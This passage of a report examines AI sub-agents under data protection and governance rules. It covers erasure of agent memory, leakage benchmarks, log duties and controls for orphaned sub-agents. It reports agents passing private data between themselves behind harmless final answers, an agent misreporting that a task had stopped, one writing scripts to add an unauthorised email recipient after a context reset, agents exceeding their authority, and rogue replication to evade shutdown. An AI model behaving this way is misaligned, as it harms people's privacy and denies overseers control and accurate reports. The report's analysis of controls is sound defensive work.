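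The ICO points out, however, that an organisation's data protection officer may find it difficult to oversee what agents do with personal data when staff create them for immediate tasks and remove them just as quickly. A hotel that deleted the recruitment sub-agent in March would have avoided the problem with the rota, but it might not have known that the sub-agent had handled health data.

The AEPD's guide is much more detailed, but it covers agents in general and doesn't assess any particular use. At EU level, the EDPB, the board of national data protection authorities, issued an opinion in December 2024 on personal data in AI models, which is a different question from what an agent writes in its notes. According to a summary by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the board's work programme for 2026–27 includes guidance on anonymisation, legitimate interest and children's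 data. The summary doesn't mention agents.

### How often agents disclose what they hold

A note in a file harms nobody until an agent acts on it or passes it on. Reid and colleagues cite a leakage rate of roughly 40% when agents summarise meetings, even when instructed to protect privacy. That figure comes from *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023), whose test did not involve agents.

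GPT-4 wrote the 20 meeting transcripts used in the test. In each, three people discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a health problem or a surprise party, and agree that the colleague mustn't know. They also mention something everyone needs to hear, such as a deadline. The colleague then joins the meeting. The model being tested has to write a summary for everyone present that leaves out the secret but includes the information everyone needs.

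The June 2023 version of GPT-4 revealed the secret in 39% of its summaries, and ChatGPT did so in 57%. Over ten attempts at each transcript, GPT-4 revealed the secret at least once for 16 of the 20. If every transcript had been equally difficult, it should have done so for nearly all of them, so the rate depends heavily on the particular meeting. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't help.

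The test shows that those models were bad at keeping track of who should know what. It doesn't give a rate for today's sub-agents, because the models are now more than three years old and the secret was in the same text as the request, not in a stored memory.

Three later studies come closer. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave models stored profiles of invented users, each with more than 100 personal details, and set tasks for which some details were necessary and others inappropriate. The highest violation rate was 69%.

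El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, tested systems in which a coordinating agent hands work to others, much as a parent does with its sub-agents. They ran 1,000 scenarios with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and looked for private data in three places:

| Where private data appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
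| The final answer | 27.2% |

A single agent doing the same work put private data in its final answer in 43.2% of runs. Dividing the work therefore kept more private data out of the final answer but spread it inside the system. In one healthcare workflow in the study, a scheduling agent sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent and then produced a harmless appointment confirmation, so someone who checked only the confirmation would have missed the disclosure.

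These figures measure unnecessary sharing, which is closer to a breach of data minimisation than to a leak to an outsider. They may also be too high, because El Yagoubi and colleagues say in one place that agents are allowed to share the fields a task needs, but in another that any private field in an internal message counts against the system.

*GateMem* (2026) is the closest to Ana's request, because it tests what an agent reveals after someone has asked it to delete something. Several people share one assistant in a hospital, an office, a school or a household. Later, somebody tries to recover the deleted detail, sometimes with a simple yes-or-no question. These are the failure rates for GPT-5.4 with two kinds of memory:

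| Setting | Whole history in the context | A-Mem, a separate memory system |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 2.3% | 6.8% |
| Office | 4.5% | 11.7% |
| Education | 7.8% | 37.2% |
| Household | 11.4% | 10.9% |

Some of the failures may not have revealed anything, because an agent also fails if it refuses to answer instead of saying that it has no such information. The best result is a bigger problem for the hotel, because it came from a method that deletes nothing. This method keeps the whole history in the model's context, so the model can still see both the detail and the request to delete it, but it usually behaves as if the detail were gone. *GateMem* tests only that behaviour and makes no claim about physical erasure. A sub-agent's answer that it has no record of a detail therefore doesn't show that the hotel has complied with Article 17.

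### The duty to keep logs

The EU's AI Act, a separate law, will require some companies to keep records of what their agents did. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that filter job applications and those that allocate work according to personal traits. The hotel's sub-agent would therefore probably count as high-risk in both of its jobs.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Articles 19 and 26 require a system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months. By comparison, Claude Code keeps transcripts for only 30 days by default.

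These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. Until December 2027, the hotel can't refuse Ana's request on the ground that the AI Act requires it to keep the log, though other laws may require it to keep some employment records.

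Even then, the conflict will be smaller than it looks, because the six-month minimum doesn't apply where other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The Act also doesn't require most high-risk systems to log the full text of everything they read.

### Keeping the log apart from the memory

The AEPD distinguishes an agent's working memory, which it uses to do its tasks, from the logs that people use to check on it. The hotel could delete Ana's note from the memory and still keep a log like this:

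1. 12 March: the recruitment sub-agent read application 4471.
2. 12 March: it saved note 88, category "health".
3. 9 June: it used note 88 to plan a rota.
4. 15 July: the hotel deleted note 88 at the applicant's request.

An investigator could see from this that health information had affected a rota, without learning the diagnosis. If only auditors can open the log, no sub-agent can act on it. The log remains personal data while the hotel can connect number 4471 with Ana, so it needs its own deletion date.

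The AEPD also recommends that shared components, such as the language model service, record only the source and type of each request. The company would keep any necessary content in separate logs for each purpose. Otherwise the service's log could combine recruitment, rota and payroll data that the hotel had kept apart.

Separation works less well when somebody needs to know why the sub-agent made a decision. An investigator would have to read Ana's message and the note to discover that the sub-agent had turned one appointment into a permanent rule. The AEPD recommends recording the inputs and intermediate data behind a decision so that it can be repeated, which is hard to reconcile with its advice to log as little as possible. Restricting access to the text doesn't erase it, so if Ana asks for erasure, the hotel can keep the text only if an exception in Article 17 covers it. The exception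 for legal obligations covers only what the hotel must keep to comply with them.

Ana might not want the text erased, though, since it is her best evidence that the hotel cost her the extra pay. Article 18 of the GDPR lets her ask the hotel to stop using the data but keep it for her legal claim. The hotel could do this by keeping the text in a restricted log.

The design of the log can also defeat the separation. Cai and colleagues propose a log whose old entries the harness can't change. If those entries contained the text of Ana's note, the note would be permanent, so the hotel would have to store the text elsewhere and put only a reference in the log. In L3M, a parent can read its descendants' logs, so it could find the deleted note there and pass it to the next sub-agent that plans a rota.

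## The Australian report on sub-agents left running and who must act

The hotel is accountable for the note about Ana, but data protection law has no rule about when the sub-agent that wrote it should end. An Australian report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, gives fuller guidance on this. Reid and colleagues wrote it at Gradient Institute, a research organisation, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released it in August 2026 as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute.

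Nobody has to follow the Australian report. For each kind of failure, Reid and colleagues describe several controls that could help, and leave each organisation to choose among them according to the risk and the cost. They make no policy recommendations, and a disclaimer says the report doesn't commit the government to any course of action. They identify who is in a position to act on each problem, without saying that those people must act.

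### Three tiers

Who can act depends on which rules the agents share. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers:

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust between agents | Who can stop a leftover sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | It knows where every agent came from | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations under an agreement, or a platform they have joined | The shared rules bind every member | Each organisation, for the agents it controls |
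| Open environments | Nobody | Agents verify each other's claims or don't trust each other | Whoever deployed it, if they can still reach it |

An organisation's tier depends on where it chooses to use its agents, not on how capable they are. It can also change tier without noticing. For example, a company that builds a service agent for human customers may not realise that it no longer governs the whole system once a customer sends their own agent to ask for a refund.

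Using a vendor's service doesn't change the tier, because Reid and colleagues count the organisation and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent. A sub-agent running on another organisation's computers may therefore belong to the first tier. It moves to the second when that organisation has its own say over what the sub-agent does.

The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents on purpose. Coding agents that create workers for parts of a job were an exception. Most sub-agents today are therefore probably in the first tier, where one organisation can apply every control itself.

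### Sub-agents whose supervisor has gone

Reid and colleagues call orphaned sub-agents "unauthorised sub-agent instances". They attribute them to gaps in how the organisation tracks its agents' identities and lifetimes, since interrupting a parent agent should also interrupt every agent below it.

The Australian report suggests three controls for sub-agents left running. The first, passing a shutdown down to every sub-agent, is meant to prevent the problem. The other two, time limits and caps on the number of sub-agents and their resources, limit the damage if some are left running anyway.

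The report discusses narrower authority and repeated checks in connection with a related problem, the "confused deputy". An agent without permission to do something asks an agent that has it, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. Language models are especially prone to this because they generally don't check the authority of whoever prompts them.

Reid and colleagues base these controls on judgement. They report no experiment on orphaned sub-agents and no figure for how common they are. For passing a shutdown on to sub-agents, they cite guidance from 2023. They acknowledge that public data on agent failures is scarce, because companies discover most failures internally and have reputations to protect.

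### An invented example: a supervisor terminated at 9:40

Suppose a furniture company's purchasing agent creates three sub-agents at 9:00. A price checker reads suppliers' catalogues. An order writer can place orders of up to $5,000 each. A delivery booker reserves lorries and runs on a freight company's platform, under that company's rules. At 9:40 a manager realises that the purchasing agent is buying stock for a shop that has closed, and terminates the agent.

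| Control | The company's own two sub-agents | The delivery booker |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown passed to all descendants | Ends both, if the signal reaches them | Ends it only if the freight company acts on the signal |
| Two-hour limit on life | Ends both at 11:00 | Ends it at 11:00 if the freight company enforces the limit |
| Caps on numbers and resources | Slows them but ends neither | Depends on the freight company's caps |
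| Narrower authority for each | Ends neither, but the price checker can't place orders | Doesn't end it, but it can only reserve lorries |
| Check at each privileged action | Blocks the next order; both keep running | Blocks the next booking if the freight company checks with the furniture company |
| Identity with a named owner | Ends neither, but shows whom to call | The same, if the freight company can verify the identity |

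Only the first two controls end a sub-agent. Passing on the shutdown is faster, but Reid and colleagues make the supervisor responsible for sending the signal. If the purchasing agent had crashed at 9:40, it would have sent nothing, so the harness should be able to send the signal too. A shutdown also doesn't cancel an order placed at 9:39. And a stop command may not work, as when Claude Code reported stopping a task that was still running.

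A time limit needs no signal from the parent, so it works even if the parent crashes. In this case, though, the sub-agents would still have 80 minutes to buy furniture for a closed shop. A shorter limit would reduce that time but could also cut off a long, legitimate job. One solution would be to make the parent renew the limit every ten minutes. The sub-agents could then work all day as long as the parent kept renewing it, and would stop by 9:50 if the parent disappeared.

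Caps give less protection than they seem to. If the company's two sub-agents can make 600 calls an hour between them, they can still make 800 before 11:00, and one call is enough to order $5,000 of chairs. A limit on total spending would help more. Orphaned sub-agents also count towards a cap on the number of sub-agents, so a replacement purchasing agent might be unable to create any of its own. That would be inconvenient, but it might lead someone to find the old ones.

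Narrowing authority, as L3M's grants do, stops an agent from getting around a ban by creating another agent that isn't banned. But the price checker can still ask the order writer to buy something, because the order writer has that authority. A check when the order is placed can stop this by verifying that the person responsible approved the purchase.

At 9:41 the order writer's own permission is still valid, because nobody has withdrawn it. The order will go through unless the system also checks whether the purchasing task is still active. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a person who loses authority partway through a task stops, while an agent that cannot refer the matter to somebody carries on.

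Reid and colleagues recommend repeating the check at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay, a retry or a change of context. They add that withdrawing a permission during a task should interrupt the agents already at work.

### Who answers for each sub-agent

Reid and colleagues want an identity for every running agent, so that the company can tell three copies of the same sub-agent apart. Each identity should lead to a named person who answers for what the agent does. The link can fail in three ways:

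- Several people share the account that the agent uses, or it belongs to nobody in particular.
- The agent works for several people, and nobody records who asked for each task.
- The identity system doesn't properly connect the agent to anyone.

They also advise against letting an agent use its owner's login. Giving the agent its own account makes it easier to see who did what, but the agent then keeps working after its owner leaves and the company closes their login. The company therefore needs to know that the agent exists, and to find it a new owner or retire it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation treats a similar question as central, namely whether the person behind a delegation can still authorise, redirect or revoke it.

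### The sub-agent at the freight company

The furniture company can't stop the delivery booker itself, but it can ask the freight company to. For organisations that share rules, Reid and colleagues suggest common identities, signed records of what each side's agents did, and automatic pauses when activity across a platform looks dangerous. They don't list a way to pass a shutdown from one organisation to another. The furniture company would have to set out that process in its contract, including how quickly the freight company must act and how it confirms that the sub-agent has ended.

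Their example shows why a late correction is harder between organisations. A company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, and the agent negotiates for several days. Partway through, a manager lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company can't simply cancel the purchase and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

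Reid and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before such deals become final. With a 30-minute period, the furniture company would have until 10:09 to cancel a lorry booked at 9:39. Few other controls can reverse what a sub-agent did before anyone noticed the problem.

If the freight platform accepted any agent, without shared rules, there might be nobody to ask. Withdrawing a credential is also harder on such a platform, because no central provider is in contact with everyone who might check it. Short-lived credentials are the usual substitute, but they are awkward for an agent meant to run for months.

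In the extreme case, which Reid and colleagues call rogue replication, an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown. They give no example of this happening. The organisation that deployed the agent can cap the agent's resources or use a less capable model, but once copies are running elsewhere, nobody has the power to shut them all down.

Reid and colleagues compare the infrastructure that agents lack to Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that issues the certificates websites need for secure connections. They think a government-funded standards body might be best placed to create an equivalent for agents, but none has taken this on.

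### When the task changes

A sub-agent can outlast its task even while its parent is still running. This happened in Ana's case, where no person decided whether the recruitment sub-agent should plan rotas.

In *When One Task Becomes Another*, Soto (2026) argues that a material change of task should require fresh authorisation from outside the agent. An agent with a legitimate goal can still find workarounds that exceed the authority given for the original task. Because the agent is trying to finish the job, the surrounding system should decide whether a new action is allowed. Under this rule, the hotel's harness would have stopped the old sub-agent from planning rotas until somebody approved the new purpose. That person might also have asked what was in the sub-agent's notes.

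An agent can switch tasks without anyone assigning it a new one. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, quotes an internal OpenAI report from October about an agent whose context was reset partway through a task. The agent then took up an unrelated, malicious email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to a message, but never ran them. Zava recommends treating a context reset or compaction as a new session for permissions, so that the harness would reload the task and its limits before the agent could use another tool. Developers can test this by forcing a reset and watching what the agent does.

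SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities found that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of thousands of test runs. That figure covers overstepping in general, so it doesn't show how many cases Soto's safeguard would prevent.

It is hard to decide which changes are material. If the agent decides, the safeguard again depends on the agent's own judgement. A harness can detect some changes, such as a request for a new tool, a message to a new recipient, or a new assignment for a finished sub-agent. It would be harder to detect an order writer splitting a $9,000 chair purchase into two orders of $4,500, because the goal and the tool haven't changed and each order is within the limit. Soto separates failures to track how one task led to another from failures to identify a task's limits, and argues that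 they need different controls. The split purchase seems to be the second kind of failure, and a cap on total spending would catch it.

Existing software can tie permissions to tasks. OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents* describes a method in which an agent starts with no permissions and gets access to particular actions only when it needs them. If the harness treats a new assignment as a new task, an old sub-agent wouldn't bring its earlier access with it, but someone would still have to decide what the new task should allow.

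### Too many approvals

One objection is that people will stop reading the requests. If each of the furniture company's three sub-agents needs approval every two minutes, the manager gets 90 requests an hour. Reading them at a minute each would take 90 minutes, so the manager will either fall behind or start approving them unread.

Reid and colleagues warn that people who oversee automation tend to trust it too much and stop forming their own view of the work. Repeated approval requests tire them until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skill to judge the work. The evidence for these warnings is better than the evidence for the report's controls on orphaned sub-agents, because Reid and colleagues can draw on research into human oversight of automation going back to the 1990s. Most of that research predates AI agents, though.

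They propose sorting actions by risk. Software can apply fixed rules to low-risk, reversible actions. A person should still review actions that are irreversible, new, likely to have a large effect or directed at another organisation, and those for which the system has low confidence. The price checker could then read catalogues all day without a person's approval, while the manager would review the furniture orders and lorry bookings. If these made up eight of the 90 requests, the manager would have more than seven minutes for each.

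Checking every privileged action therefore doesn't require asking a person each time. Software can check whether the purchasing task is still active, and in the example that check alone would have blocked every order after 9:40.

Sorting actions by risk moves some of the difficulty to whoever writes the rules. A company that lets software approve orders under $500 may get a long series of orders for $490. A harmless-looking action can also matter later, as when the recruitment sub-agent saved a note about Ana's health.

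Reid and colleagues also propose a maximum workload for each reviewer, though they don't suggest a number. The company would track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each and how often they refuse. If there are too many requests, it should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. To test the reviews, the company can mix known mistakes in with the real requests and count how many the reviewers catch. They also recommend leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that reviewers keep their skills. A reviewer also needs the power to stop an agent or take away its tools, because refusing one request doesn't prevent the agent from making another.

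### Singapore and the United States

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026, and Rahmat Lim's *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) dates an update to 20 May. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* describes compliance as voluntary but notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company that ignores the framework and leaves a sub-agent running can therefore still be responsible for the result.

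The framework has four parts, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new model AI governance framework for agentic AI*. Organisations should limit an agent's powers from the start, require human approval at set checkpoints, apply technical controls throughout the agent's lifecycle, and help users act responsibly. Reid and colleagues recommend similar checkpoints for high-risk actions. FutureCIO's examples of lifecycle controls are baseline testing and restricting agents to approved services. These examples control an agent before and during its work but don't cover retiring it.

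Reid and colleagues cite the Singapore framework when they advise putting agents in the same identity system as an organisation's other users. This could help with retiring agents, because companies usually have a procedure for closing an account when an employee leaves. For a sub-agent, the company would still need something to trigger that procedure in place of a resignation.

FutureCIO describes the framework as highlighting emerging best practices, so its controls rest mainly on judgement and experience. The framework recommends that organisations test their agents, which is different from testing whether its controls work.

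The American work is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible project for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It is a draft open for comment, so it isn't binding and sets no rule for how long an agent should last. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* summarises its subject as how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that work with little human supervision. Those questions come before the question of retiring agents, because a company has to identify an agent before it can close its account.

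For now, the closest thing to a retirement rule is deprovisioning as described in the OpenID Foundation's white paper, which isn't binding either.

NIST's project could provide some of the missing evidence. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* reports that the agency proposes a laboratory demonstration with products already on the market, leading to a practical guide. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses to the paper and was due to discuss the next steps on 10 November. The laboratory could usefully terminate a parent agent and check an hour later which of its sub-agents are still running and which credentials still work.
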